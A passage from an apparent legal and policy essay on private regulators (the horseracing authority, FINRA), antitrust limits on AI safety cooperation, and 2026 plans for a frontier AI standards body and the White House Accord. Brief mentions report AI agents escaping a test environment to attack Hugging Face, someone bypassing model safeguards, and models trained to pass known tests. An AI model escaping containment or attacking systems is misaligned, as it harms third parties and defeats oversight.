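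Congress amended the law within weeks. The FTC may now "abrogate, add to, and modify" the Authority's rules, a power modelled on the one the SEC has over FINRA. The Fifth and Sixth Circuits both accepted that the amendment had solved the problem with rule-making, but they disagreed about enforcement.

On June 30, 2025, three days after its decision on the telephone fund, the Supreme Court vacated the Fifth Circuit's latest judgment and told it to think again in light of that decision, as SCOTUSblog's *National Horsemen’s Benevolent and Protective Association v. Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority* records. It did the same with rulings from the Sixth and Eighth Circuits. These orders didn't decide whether the act was constitutional, and the two courts that have ruled since have kept to their earlier views:

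| Appeals court | Before June 2025 | Since |
|---|---|---|
| Fifth Circuit | 2022: rule-making invalid. 2024: rule-making valid after the amendment, enforcement invalid | June 11, 2026: same result as in 2024 |
| Sixth Circuit | 2023: amended act valid on its face | December 17, 2025: same result |
| Eighth Circuit | 2024: challenge rejected by a divided panel | No new ruling by mid-2026 |

The Sixth Circuit unanimously upheld the horseracing safety law. Its chief judge, Jeffrey Sutton, wrote that the Authority "lacks the final say over rulemaking and enforcement" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Sixth Circuit Again Finds Horseracing Safety Law Constitutional*, 2025). An administrative law judge at the FTC can reconsider any penalty from scratch, and the FTC's commissioners can then do the same. The court also thought the FTC could use its new rule-making power to limit searches, or even require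 the Authority to get permission before starting a case.

Judge Duncan, writing for the Fifth Circuit in *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (2026), replied that review after a penalty comes too late. By then the Authority has investigated, searched, charged and fined somebody, and the penalty takes effect at once unless an official agrees to suspend it. He imagined a city that let private car enthusiasts pull over drivers and give them speeding tickets, which the police reviewed afterwards, and reasoned that anybody would say the enthusiasts were enforcing the law.

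Duncan also cited real cases. In one, a veterinarian still had two buckets of a newly banned substance in his trailer two weeks after the ban began, because he had forgotten to remove them. Private investigators searched the trailer, and the Authority fined him $5,000 and barred him from practice for 14 months. An administrative law judge upheld the penalty, and the FTC declined to take the case. In another, a woman facing a $55,000 fine and a four-year ban settled with the Authority, so the FTC never decided whether the penalty was right.

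The US government has defended the act with a simpler example in *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (Sauer, Shumate and colleagues, 2026). In its example, the Authority watches a video to see whether a jockey struck a horse too often with a riding crop. The FTC could watch the same video and reach its own decision, which would make the Authority's ruling little more than a recommendation.

Part of the disagreement comes from the form of the lawsuits. The challengers attacked the act on its face, so they had to show that it could never operate lawfully. The riding crop example is a good answer to that claim, but it does not resolve the veterinarian's case, because reviewing the fine cannot undo a search. The Sixth Circuit left such problems for later cases about particular penalties, while Duncan thought the structure itself was at fault.

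Duncan's strongest point is that the act lets the Authority sue for an injunction and gives the FTC no role before or after the suit. The Sixth Circuit suggested that the FTC could require advance permission, which might fix this, but Duncan argued that an agency can't rewrite a division of powers that Congress put in the statute. A separate part of the act, on deceptive horse sales, lets the Authority only recommend a case to the FTC, so Congress evidently knew how to keep the agency in charge of enforcement and chose not to do so elsewhere.

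Duncan also distinguished the Authority from FINRA. The SEC can investigate brokers itself, take over enforcement, remove FINRA's directors for cause and withdraw its recognition. The FTC has none of these powers over the racing body. He expressed no opinion on whether FINRA is constitutional.

The Supreme Court may soon take up the disagreement. The federal government and the Authority have asked it to review the Fifth Circuit's ruling, and Oklahoma and others have asked it to review the Sixth Circuit's. On August 28, 2026, the government urged the justices to hear the Fifth Circuit cases and put Oklahoma's on hold. All the petitions were still pending on September 8, according to the Congressional Research Service.

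Gulf Coast Racing, a Texas racetrack company, has filed another petition. Supreme Court Report, an unofficial tracking site, lists it among those more likely to succeed. The company argues that the Authority's directors are in effect federal officers, so the president or another proper official must appoint them. The Fifth Circuit rejected that claim because it considered the Authority private. Incorporating the body privately therefore avoids the rules on appointing officers but exposes it to the nondelegation doctrine.

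The Authority still operates in much of the country. Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update* reported in mid-2026 that Texas tracks couldn't send their race broadcasts to other states, because Texas had not accepted the Authority's rules, while Louisiana tracks could under an injunction. A national standard whose legality depends on the local appeals court works poorly for horses, which travel between states, and would work worse for AI models, which developers sell everywhere at once.

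### A broker facing expulsion

Alpine Securities v. FINRA concerns a narrower part of the same problem. FINRA accused Alpine, a broker in Utah, of breaching an order from an earlier disciplinary case and began a fast-track proceeding to expel it. Expulsion would have closed Alpine's business, and the SEC could have reviewed the decision only after it took effect.

In November 2024, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., barred FINRA from expelling Alpine until the SEC had reviewed the case or the deadline for requesting a review had passed. The court found that Alpine would probably succeed in showing that a private body can't put a firm out of business before the government has reviewed the decision. It let FINRA's proceeding continue. The ruling was preliminary, and the Supreme Court declined to hear Alpine's appeal in June 2025.

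The decision is much more workable than Duncan's. If private bodies needed an official's permission for every investigation, they would work much more slowly, and the agency would need many more staff. The Washington court required government review when the harm becomes irreversible. An order to withdraw an AI model from sale could be just as damaging as expulsion, since customers may move to a rival and stay there.

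### Writing a law that survives

The Supreme Court hasn't settled how much supervision enforcement needs, so a careful legislator would write an AI law to pass the stricter test while leaving the private body enough power to be useful.

The requirements for rule-making are fairly clear. The private body can draft rules, but they should take effect only when a supervising agency approves them, and the agency should be free to reject or change them on policy grounds. The original racing act failed because the FTC could check only whether a rule was consistent with the law. NERC's position is probably safer because FERC can refuse a standard on policy grounds, though it can't rewrite one.

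Penalties should not take effect until the agency has had a chance to review them, as with NERC's fines. The agency should be able to reconsider both the facts and the size of the penalty, and to investigate firms itself. It is safest to let only the agency file lawsuits, since the private body's power to sue was the weakest part of the racing act. An AI model could do serious harm while a penalty awaits review, so the law should also let the agency issue emergency orders. The private body could recommend an order within hours, and a public official would sign it.

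The statute should expressly authorise the private body. The FCC lacked such authorisation when it created USAC. The statute should also keep competitors from controlling decisions about each other. The Fifth Circuit rejected a claim that self-interested directors made the racing act unfair, because the challengers hadn't shown that the directors had a financial interest in regulating competitors. A board of AI company employees, like that of the Frontier Model Forum, would be far more vulnerable to such a claim if it could fine a rival.

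A levy needs a legal limit on its amount or its purpose. The beef act fixes a rate, EU law limits non-members' charges to the cost of particular activities, and the American telephone fund may collect enough to fund a defined service. An AI statute could limit both amount and purpose by setting a maximum percentage of revenue and listing the research it may fund. At 0.1 per cent, a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue would owe $20 million a year, which is more than the AI Safety Fund has raised from all its backers since 2023.

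## Competition law: when safety cooperation becomes collusion

AI developers can set up a research fund or a safety code without waiting for legislation, but antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A safety purpose doesn't exempt such agreements. Authorities acted against car makers over their joint work on cleaner exhausts in the United States in 1969 and in Europe in 2021.

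### Cleaner cars, held back by agreement

In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association. It accused them of conspiring since 1953 to eliminate competition in pollution controls. The companies had pooled their research, and from 1955 they let each other use their patents on pollution devices without royalties.

That much resembles a pooled fund, but according to the complaint, the companies had also agreed that none of them would install a new device until all of them did. Early in 1964 they told California that they couldn't install exhaust controls before the 1967 model year, although the department said they could have done it for 1966. That June California approved four devices from outside manufacturers, which triggered a requirement for controls on 1966 models. By August the car makers had found they could meet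 the deadline with their own equipment.

The companies settled the case before trial, and a federal court approved the settlement in October 1969. They admitted nothing, but they had to stop agreeing on installation dates and stop exchanging confidential research on pollution controls. They also had to license the shared patents for free to anyone who asked.

The European case involved a narrower agreement. From 2009 to 2014, engineers from BMW, Daimler and the Volkswagen group met to discuss a system that cleans diesel exhaust with a urea solution called AdBlue. A car with a bigger tank can use more of the fluid between refills, and so remove more nitrogen oxides. The companies agreed on tank sizes and the distance between refills. They also removed any doubt about whether one of them would clean its exhaust better than the law required.

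In July 2021, the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, fined Volkswagen €502 million and BMW €373 million. Daimler escaped a fine of about €727 million because it had reported the cartel. All three admitted taking part. The Commission had never before punished a cartel purely for limiting technical development, so it told the companies which parts of their cooperation had been acceptable. They could standardise the tank's filler neck, discuss quality standards for the fluid, and develop dosing software together, none of which limited how clean a company could make its cars.

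AI developers could make the same mistake with an agreement that looks responsible. A shared minimum for safety tests is probably fine. But a promise to do no more than the minimum would resemble the one the Commission punished, and a promise to hold back a better safeguard until every company has it would resemble the one the Justice Department alleged. Either promise would also stop Amodei's "race to the top", in which companies win recruits by being safer than their rivals, from working.

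Most proposals for AI restraint would slow the development of models, whereas the car makers slowed the development of safeguards. That difference matters a lot morally but less in antitrust law, because developers also compete on how powerful their models are.

### Why safety is a weak defence

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost any contract restrains somebody, so the Supreme Court applies the section only to unreasonable restraints. American courts identify these in two ways.

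Some agreements between competitors are illegal *per se*, meaning that courts condemn them without examining their effects. These include agreements to fix prices, rig bids, divide up customers or simply produce less, and the Justice Department can prosecute them as crimes. Courts judge most other agreements under the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff must first show that the agreement substantially harms competition. If the defendants then show that it also helps competition, the plaintiff can still win by showing that a less restrictive agreement could have achieved the same benefit.

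The law firm Holland & Knight argues that the legality of an agreement to slow AI development would depend on how a court classifies it. A court could treat the agreement as a plain restriction of output, and the firm thinks a safety justification would then probably not make it lawful. It contrasts this with an agreement to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable.

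Even under the rule of reason, safety is a difficult defense. In National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States (1978), the Supreme Court considered an ethics code that barred the society's members from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless work and endanger the public. The Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act." It reasoned that Congress had already decided that competition benefits the quality and safety of products as well as their price, so the engineers couldn't defend the code by arguing that competition was harmful in their profession.

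Under the decision, developers can still argue that a safety rule improves competition. A common test, for instance, might help customers compare models and make them more willing to buy one. But the case for slowing down is that competition is pushing developers to take risks with everybody's lives, which is very close to the engineers' argument. An expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) believes the ruling arguably bars courts from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition.

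AI developers could reply that the engineers were protecting their fees, whereas a slowdown might prevent a catastrophe that no customer could avoid by switching suppliers. This argument has some merit because the 1978 decision concerned bidding, not a product that its own makers considered dangerous. Still, a company would take a big risk by relying on a court to make that distinction.

### Standards as a weapon

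Companies can also misuse a safety standard to keep out a rival, and two Supreme Court cases show why courts closely examine who wrote the standard.

American Society of Mechanical Engineers v. Hydrolevel (1982) concerned a device that shuts off a boiler when its water runs low. The society wrote the leading American safety code for boilers. Hydrolevel had introduced a version with a time delay and won an important customer from McDonnell & Miller, which dominated the market. A McDonnell & Miller executive was vice-chairman of the society's subcommittee for that part of the code. He helped draft a question to the society about time delays, and the subcommittee's chairman wrote an answer implying that they were unsafe. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen then showed the answer to customers.

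The Court held the society itself liable by six votes to three, even though the society had gained nothing and its leaders hadn't approved the scheme. It was liable because the volunteers had spoken with its apparent authority. A standards body for AI would run the same risk each time an employee of one developer interpreted a rule that affected another developer.

Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head (1988) was a dispute over the pipes that carry electrical wires through buildings. Makers of steel pipe feared that the National Fire Protection Association would approve plastic pipe in its electrical code, so they recruited 230 people to join the association and vote at its annual meeting. The proposal to approve plastic pipe lost, 394 to 390.

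Competitors may generally lobby a government together without breaking antitrust law, even for a rule that would hurt their rivals. The steel makers argued that this exemption covered them, because many states and cities copied the code into law. The Court disagreed, seven to two. The association was a private body whose members had a financial interest in the result, so packing its meeting was different from petitioning a legislature.

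There were real questions about plastic pipe, including whether it gave off toxic fumes in a fire. Such disputes typically involve a real safety concern. For example, a rule that developers must be able to withdraw a dangerous model at any time could be sensible, but it would also exclude every company that publishes its model's weights for anyone to download. A court would examine whether the standards body had considered the evidence through a fair procedure, or whether the companies selling closed models had outvoted the others.

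### What the research and standards laws protect

Congress has twice reduced the legal risk of cooperation. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984 and originally covered only research, requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason. Members of a venture can also notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing their agreement. If they do, anyone who successfully sues them over conduct covered by the notification recovers only actual losses, instead of the usual three times that amount.

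The act excludes exchanges of information about prices, costs or sales that the research doesn't require. With narrow exceptions, it also excludes agreements that restrict a member's other research. It would therefore suit a fund for safety research but wouldn't protect a promise by the fund's members to stop training larger models.

The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 gives similar protection to organisations that write voluntary standards through an open and balanced process with a right of appeal, but it does not protect the companies that take part. A body that admitted only leading developers might not qualify, because its process wouldn't be open to everyone affected.

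EU law automatically exempts joint research by competitors if their combined share of the relevant market is no more than 25 per cent and each partner has full access to the results. Partners lose the exemption if they agree to limit their output or sales, with some exceptions for joint production. The largest AI developers together probably exceed the 25 per cent limit in any market the Commission would define. They could still cooperate, but they would have to show that the benefits of their agreement outweighed the harm and that consumers got a fair share of those benefits.

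### The request for a waiver

Amodei published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12, 2026. Two months earlier, AI agents that OpenAI was testing had broken out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Amodei wanted companies to give outside evaluators permanent, employee-like access to their work, which Anthropic promised to do unilaterally. He then wanted frontier developers in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Finally, he proposed coordination with authoritarian governments.

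The second step is the one that raises antitrust problems. Holland & Knight describe a possible version in which a model that reached a given level of hacking skill would have to pass certain alignment checks before its developer continued. Companies could also limit the computing power they use, the kinds of training they run, or their use of AI to build better AI.

Amodei wrote that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging", and that the government could help by mediating or by issuing "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered that his company didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to start building confidence in its safety.

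Companies also seem to have asked for more than a waiver to talk to each other. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that they had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown.

"Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," said Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the FTC, as quoted in an article on Mondaq. He suspected that established companies wanted rules that newcomers couldn't afford to follow and permission to stop competing among themselves. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* made the same accusation and argued that heavy regulation would benefit Anthropic by crushing start-ups.

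Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable given what the boiler and steel-pipe companies did, but wanting both regulation and an exemption isn't necessarily a sign of bad faith. Amodei called regulation the most effective method because it also covers companies that refuse to cooperate, and he proposed voluntary standards in parallel because "passing laws can take time" (quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). An exemption that ended once a law took effect would fit that argument better than a permanent one.

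Other current and former officials doubted that the companies needed special treatment. Lina Khan, who led the FTC under President Biden, said existing laws could already deal with dangerous and defective products and AI was not exempt from them. Jonathan Kanter, who ran the Justice Department's antitrust division in the same years, said companies "do not need to coordinate in order to deliver safe and secure products". He added that legitimate work on safety and security needed no exemption because antitrust law didn't prohibit it. Stanley Woodward, the division's current head, invited any frontier developer with a concern to come in for a meeting.

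They are probably right about research, warnings and tests. But Kanter's first point doesn't refute the case for a slowdown, because any developer can make its own model safer without consulting its rivals, but may achieve nothing by holding back a dangerous model alone. Khan relies on existing law, but a lawsuit over a defective product usually comes after the product has hurt somebody.

Academic and legal commentators have drawn a similar line between safety work and a slowdown. In March 2026, Felstead argued in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* that policymakers already had the means to relieve developers' fear of antitrust liability. In June, he warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the law might prevent a coordinated and verified pause. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*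 that developers have more room for collective safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

### Guidance, and what it can't do

Woodward pointed to a precedent from 2014, when the Justice Department and the FTC stated that companies could usually share technical information about cyberattacks without raising antitrust concerns. The statement covered information such as the digital signature of an attack and ways to block it. It did not extend the same assurance to sharing prices, output or business plans. In September 2026, the Justice Department was reportedly considering updated guidance for AI.

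The two agencies are also rewriting their general guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000. Several antitrust experts surveyed in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) wanted the new version to bring back safe harbours, which are clearly described kinds of conduct that the agencies promise not to challenge. Most experts in the Chamber's November survey on AI opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would be useful. Neither agency appears to have issued guidance on AI safety cooperation by the start of December.

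A developer can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. The FTC gives similar advisory opinions. Either would help with a defined project such as a shared incident database.

Agency guidance and letters mainly describe what the agencies themselves will do. If the "narrow waiver" came from an agency, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs, who are the most likely to seek damages, could still sue. A court might find the agency's view persuasive but would not have to follow it.

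Informal approval from a president does not protect companies from antitrust liability. In United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil (1940), oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices pointed out that federal officials had known about their programme and encouraged it. The Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity, because Congress had specified how companies could get it and they hadn't followed that procedure. AI companies should remember that case when they carry out the accord they signed at the White House on September 29, 2026. According to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), they agreed to meet regularly and establish safety standards, with no formal means of enforcement.

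Section 708 of the Defense Production Act lets the president bring competitors together in a voluntary agreement when national defence requires it. Companies that follow an approved agreement have a defence against antitrust claims, including private ones. The attorney general must first find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the same purpose. The government used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the Covid pandemic. Section 708 might work for protecting model weights from foreign spies, but using it to slow American AI development would require the president to believe that doing so served national defence.

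### Subscribers sue

Six days after Amodei's essay appeared, four people who paid for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also known as xAI) and Google in a federal court in northern California. They want to represent paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this makes a subscription worth less.

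Most of the alleged coordination took place in public on September 12. Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded to the essay that day, and the plaintiffs treat their support as agreement to a common plan. The complaint also cites a July 2026 statement in which senior employees of several developers acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" and asked the government to support a global effort (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

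The plaintiffs accept that each company may slow down by itself. They object to replacing "individual accountability" with "collective restraint". Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, also argued that safety would suffer if powerful companies controlled it through private deals. The car cases partly support him, since the companies cooperated to avoid doing better.

To win, the plaintiffs must prove an agreement. Under Bell Atlantic v. Twombly (2007), a complaint needs facts that plausibly suggest one, and similar behaviour by rivals isn't enough if each could have chosen it independently. Leaders of three rival companies endorsed Amodei's proposal on the day it appeared, which is more than similar behaviour. But saying "we should slow down" isn't a promise to do so, and Amodei's essay treated some of the coordination as still needing the government's help. The July statement is even weaker evidence,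 because it asked for government action, and competitors are allowed to do that together.

The plaintiffs would also have to show that the agreement itself caused them a loss. OpenAI, for example, had its own reasons to slow down and might have done so anyway. Holland & Knight report that it paused some training after the Hugging Face attack. It is also hard to put a dollar value on a model being released a few months later than it might have been.

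The potential antitrust damages are large enough to frighten companies. Suppose 10 million people pay $20 a month for a service, and an illegal agreement to slow development makes it worth 10 per cent less for six months. Each subscriber loses $12, for a total of $120 million. US antitrust law triples that to $360 million, which is 30 times what the AI Safety Fund has raised. Any one of the companies can be liable for the whole sum, and under a 1981 Supreme Court decision it can't make the others pay their share.

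SpaceXAI tried to leave the joint case by invoking arbitration, which would move claims against it out of open court, and the plaintiffs opposed this on October 27 (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). By November 16 the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself from the case (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). That decision was procedural and didn't establish that the companies had agreed to anything.

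### Five kinds of cooperation, from safest to riskiest

The risk depends heavily on details, but under American law the order is probably this:

| Act | Legal risk | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pooling research money | Low | Produces research that companies might not fund alone, and a 1984 law protects it |
| Sharing incident data | Low, if technical | Resembles the sharing of cyber threats, but can reveal business plans |
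| Adopting a common test | Moderate | Helps customers and regulators, but can shut out rivals |
| Refusing to deal with non-members | High | May be an illegal boycott, especially if non-members need what the group withholds |
| Agreeing to delay releases | Very high | Resembles a direct restriction of output |

A research fund stays near the top of this table as long as its members remain free to do their own research, publish more and adopt better safeguards. The members should notify the competition agencies. A fund open to any developer that pays its share would be easier to defend than one that kept its results from smaller rivals.

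Incident reports carry more antitrust risk when they reveal commercial plans along with technical findings. A report that a certain type of prompt gets past a company's filter helps other companies protect themselves, but a report that the company's next model failed a test and won't be released before March also shows competitors how much time they have. Companies can reduce the risk by sending reports through an independent body that removes dates, customer details and commercial plans. The Frontier Model Forum's ban on using shared information to improve products also helps, but a rival could still change its release date in response to a warning about a delayed model without using the information to improve its product.

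The competition risk of a common test depends largely on what the companies have agreed to do when a model fails. If each company decides for itself how to respond to the score, the test mainly provides information, but if they have all promised not to release a model that fails, they have agreed on a condition for selling it. A court might still accept this as an ordinary safety standard if the test measures a real danger and some evidence supports the pass mark. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which critics already call a cartel, would need to be careful about both conditions.

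Developers who share a safety code could solve part of the free-rider problem by refusing to deal with outsiders, but courts have long distrusted private groups that enforce their rules this way. The developers might agree, for example, not to buy from any cloud company that served a developer outside the code. In Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their private telephone lines to a Texas securities dealer who wasn't a member. It gave him no reasons and no hearing. The Supreme Court said this would ordinarily be an illegal boycott, and that the exchange's legal duty to regulate its members couldn't excuse it without a fair procedure. AI developers have no such duty, so they couldn't use it as a defense even if their procedure were fair.

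Expelling a member carries less legal risk than organising a boycott. In Northwest Wholesale Stationers v. Pacific Stationery (1985), the Court declined to treat an expulsion from a buying cooperative as automatically illegal, because nobody had shown that the cooperative had market power or controlled something its competitors needed. An AI association could therefore probably expel a company that broke its code with little legal risk, if companies didn't need membership to compete. But companies would then have little reason to fear expulsion. A more damaging expulsion would enforce the code better but also carry more legal risk.

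An agreement to delay releases has the worst legal prospects, since customers would get a product later because its makers had agreed not to compete. A company can safely decide on a delay by itself, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay, but it should still be careful about addressing its rivals. In 2006 the FTC settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to describe the terms on which he would end a price war with his only major competitor. A developer would be making a similar offer, though for a better reason, if it publicly offered to delay its next model for three months on the condition that its rivals did the same.

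A legal limit on the pace of development would remove most of this risk, because companies that obey a statute aren't making an agreement with each other. On November 30 Amodei proposed principles for legislation that include "a speed limit on recursive self-improvement" (quoted in Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei*, 2026). Recursive self-improvement means the use of AI to build more capable AI. His competitors could lobby with him for that limit without a waiver, but they couldn't agree to observe it before Congress acted.

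## The 2026 plans for an industry standards body for frontier AI

Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Congress is at an impasse over AI legislation. Meanwhile, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a private body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, to write safety standards for companies that build the most advanced models. In September 2026 they also signed an accord at the White House, along with Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Neither the planned body nor the accord has any penalties so far.

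### Hassabis's proposal

The plan for a standards body goes back to July 2026, when Demis Hassabis, then chief executive of Google DeepMind, published his framework for frontier AI. He wanted the United States to set up a body like FINRA, under federal oversight, with independent technical experts and open-source representatives on its board. Hassabis gave up running Google's AI efforts in August and is now Google DeepMind's chair, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026).

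The body would first choose benchmarks, which are standard tests of what a model can do, and set thresholds on them. A company whose model reached the thresholds would count as a "Frontier Lab". At first, Frontier Labs would hand over new models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. The body would test the models for dangerous skills in hacking and biology, and could check AI agents for signs of deception or attempts to bypass their safeguards. Federal agencies and the US National Laboratories would help with tests related to national security.

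Developers would advise on the first tests. Later the body would write its own secret tests, because a company that knows the questions can train its model to pass. It would also replace outdated tests, perhaps every quarter. Once the procedure had proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass before anyone could deploy them in the United States.

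Hassabis wrote that the voluntary review would start "up to 30 days" before release, which limits how long a company has to wait, although Fortune (2026) described it as "at least 30 days". A developer that submits its model could still lose a month to a rival that doesn't. Amodei regarded a six-week delay as very substantial, so a month isn't trivial, although part of it would overlap with ordinary launch preparations.

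A harder problem is that the thresholds could exempt dangerous models. Hassabis wants the benchmarks to keep pace with the field and would exempt every model that falls short of them, but a model doesn't become less dangerous because better ones exist. If the best models can help somebody build a biological weapon this year, a smaller company's model may be able to do the same next year, when it no longer counts as frontier-class. The body could deal with this by keeping a fixed threshold for each dangerous skill alongside the moving one for general ability.

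Hassabis expects most of the money to come from industry. He says the funding must be "substantial", to attract good staff and pay for computing power, but gives no figure. If the body cost $99 million a year, as INPO did in 2010, and three companies split the bill equally, each would pay $33 million a year, more than twice the AI Safety Fund's total so far.

Hassabis also doesn't explain how the tests would become compulsory, writing only that "formalisation could quickly follow". FINRA and NERC got their power over firms from acts of Congress, and the horse-racing cases suggest that a federal agency would need the authority to overrule the body. He adds that the body could coordinate a slowdown among Frontier Labs if the risks became serious enough. Without a law to back it, a slowdown would carry the same antitrust risk as any other agreement to delay releases.

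### How the plan lost its government

Hassabis hoped the body would be running "before year-end" and said he was hearing positive signals from the administration, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Peers reported in *Hassabis’ AI Standards Idea Gets Support* that Altman and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, were among those who praised the idea. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) found that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis agreed on the outline. All three wanted outsiders to test frontier models before public release, and they wanted a body that could limit access to any model it judged too dangerous.

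The administration had reason to listen because it was already improvising its responses to safety problems. In June, the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models after a report that someone had bypassed their safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone for 18 days, according to Biometric Update's *Who sets the rules for AI agent identity and accountability?*. A standing body with agreed tests might have handled the problem with less disruption.

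The White House drafted an executive order on a public-private regulator, but the draft stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) attributes this to a lack of support inside the administration. *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李) attributes it to public opposition from Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang. Both explanations may be right, and both come from the same report in The Information, which relied on unnamed sources. After the draft stalled, the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government got more involved.

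On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of the year or early in 2027. As of early December, neither the companies nor any major news organisation appears to have announced a launch.

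### What the Standards Authority would do

李 lists four planned tasks for the Standards Authority:

- supporting outside tests of models before release
- setting rules for how developers report safety and security incidents
- spelling out how developers should carry out safety promises they have already made
- certifying independent auditors.

Work on existing promises could be useful. For example, a common definition of the "significant lead" in Anthropic's pledge would at least let outsiders debate whether a developer has one.

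The working group hasn't decided whether the Authority should also test models itself. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, already does some testing. Some members of the group doubt that CAISI has the resources for increasingly complex tests and want to add more, but the group hasn't settled how to divide the work. Duplicate tests would waste some time, but it would be worse if companies advertised an easier private test to customers and the government's stricter results got less attention.

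Membership is also unsettled. The planners don't expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, but could include them later if their models became capable enough. The Authority would choose the benchmarks used to judge capability, so its founders could have a large say in which competitors are assessed. Stan reports that nobody has set out what enforcement powers the Authority would have.

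The group has discussed candidates for the top jobs, including the former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice and Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. It hadn't yet approached everyone on its list. One candidate for scientific adviser, Paul Christiano, advises CAISI and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation. He would bring experience of government and industry, but the Authority would have to keep him out of decisions about OpenAI for its competitors to trust those decisions.

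### The White House Accord

On September 29, five days after the report about the Standards Authority, President Trump and six technology companies signed a one-page "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". It is better known as the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, after the term Trump wants the government to use instead of "artificial intelligence". The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Zuckerberg and Huang, who had reportedly helped stall the executive order, both signed. Microsoft and Amazon, two of the Frontier Model Forum's six members, did not sign.

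Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces much of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, especially on cyber, biological and chemical threats, and stop it from hacking other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
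3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditor, and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The layers give bad news several ways to reach a company's leaders, which would help if a manager tried to hide it. But Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the signatories set no level of danger at which a company must stop, no penalties, and no common auditor or testing method. The auditor assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended", so a company whose controls are designed to do little could pass easily. Certification under Responsible Care had the same weakness.

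The Accord set no deadlines either, but the companies agreed to some at a meeting with administration officials on December 3, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*:

| Date | What each company should have done |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Formed its internal team, hired an external auditor and announced a process for putting its controls in place |
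| January 31, 2027 | Set minimum internal standards for its controls, and held a board committee meeting to review compliance (the companies "will aim to" do the latter) |

The companies are due to hire auditors by the end of December, but the Standards Authority, which is supposed to certify auditors, may not exist by then. Each company will probably choose and pay its first auditor without any agreed test of the auditor's competence or independence.

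The signatories also promised to meet regularly to update safety standards as models improve, and wrote that over time it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Amodei told reporters the Accord was only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser David Sacks treated the work as finished, according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

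### When a broken promise is illegal

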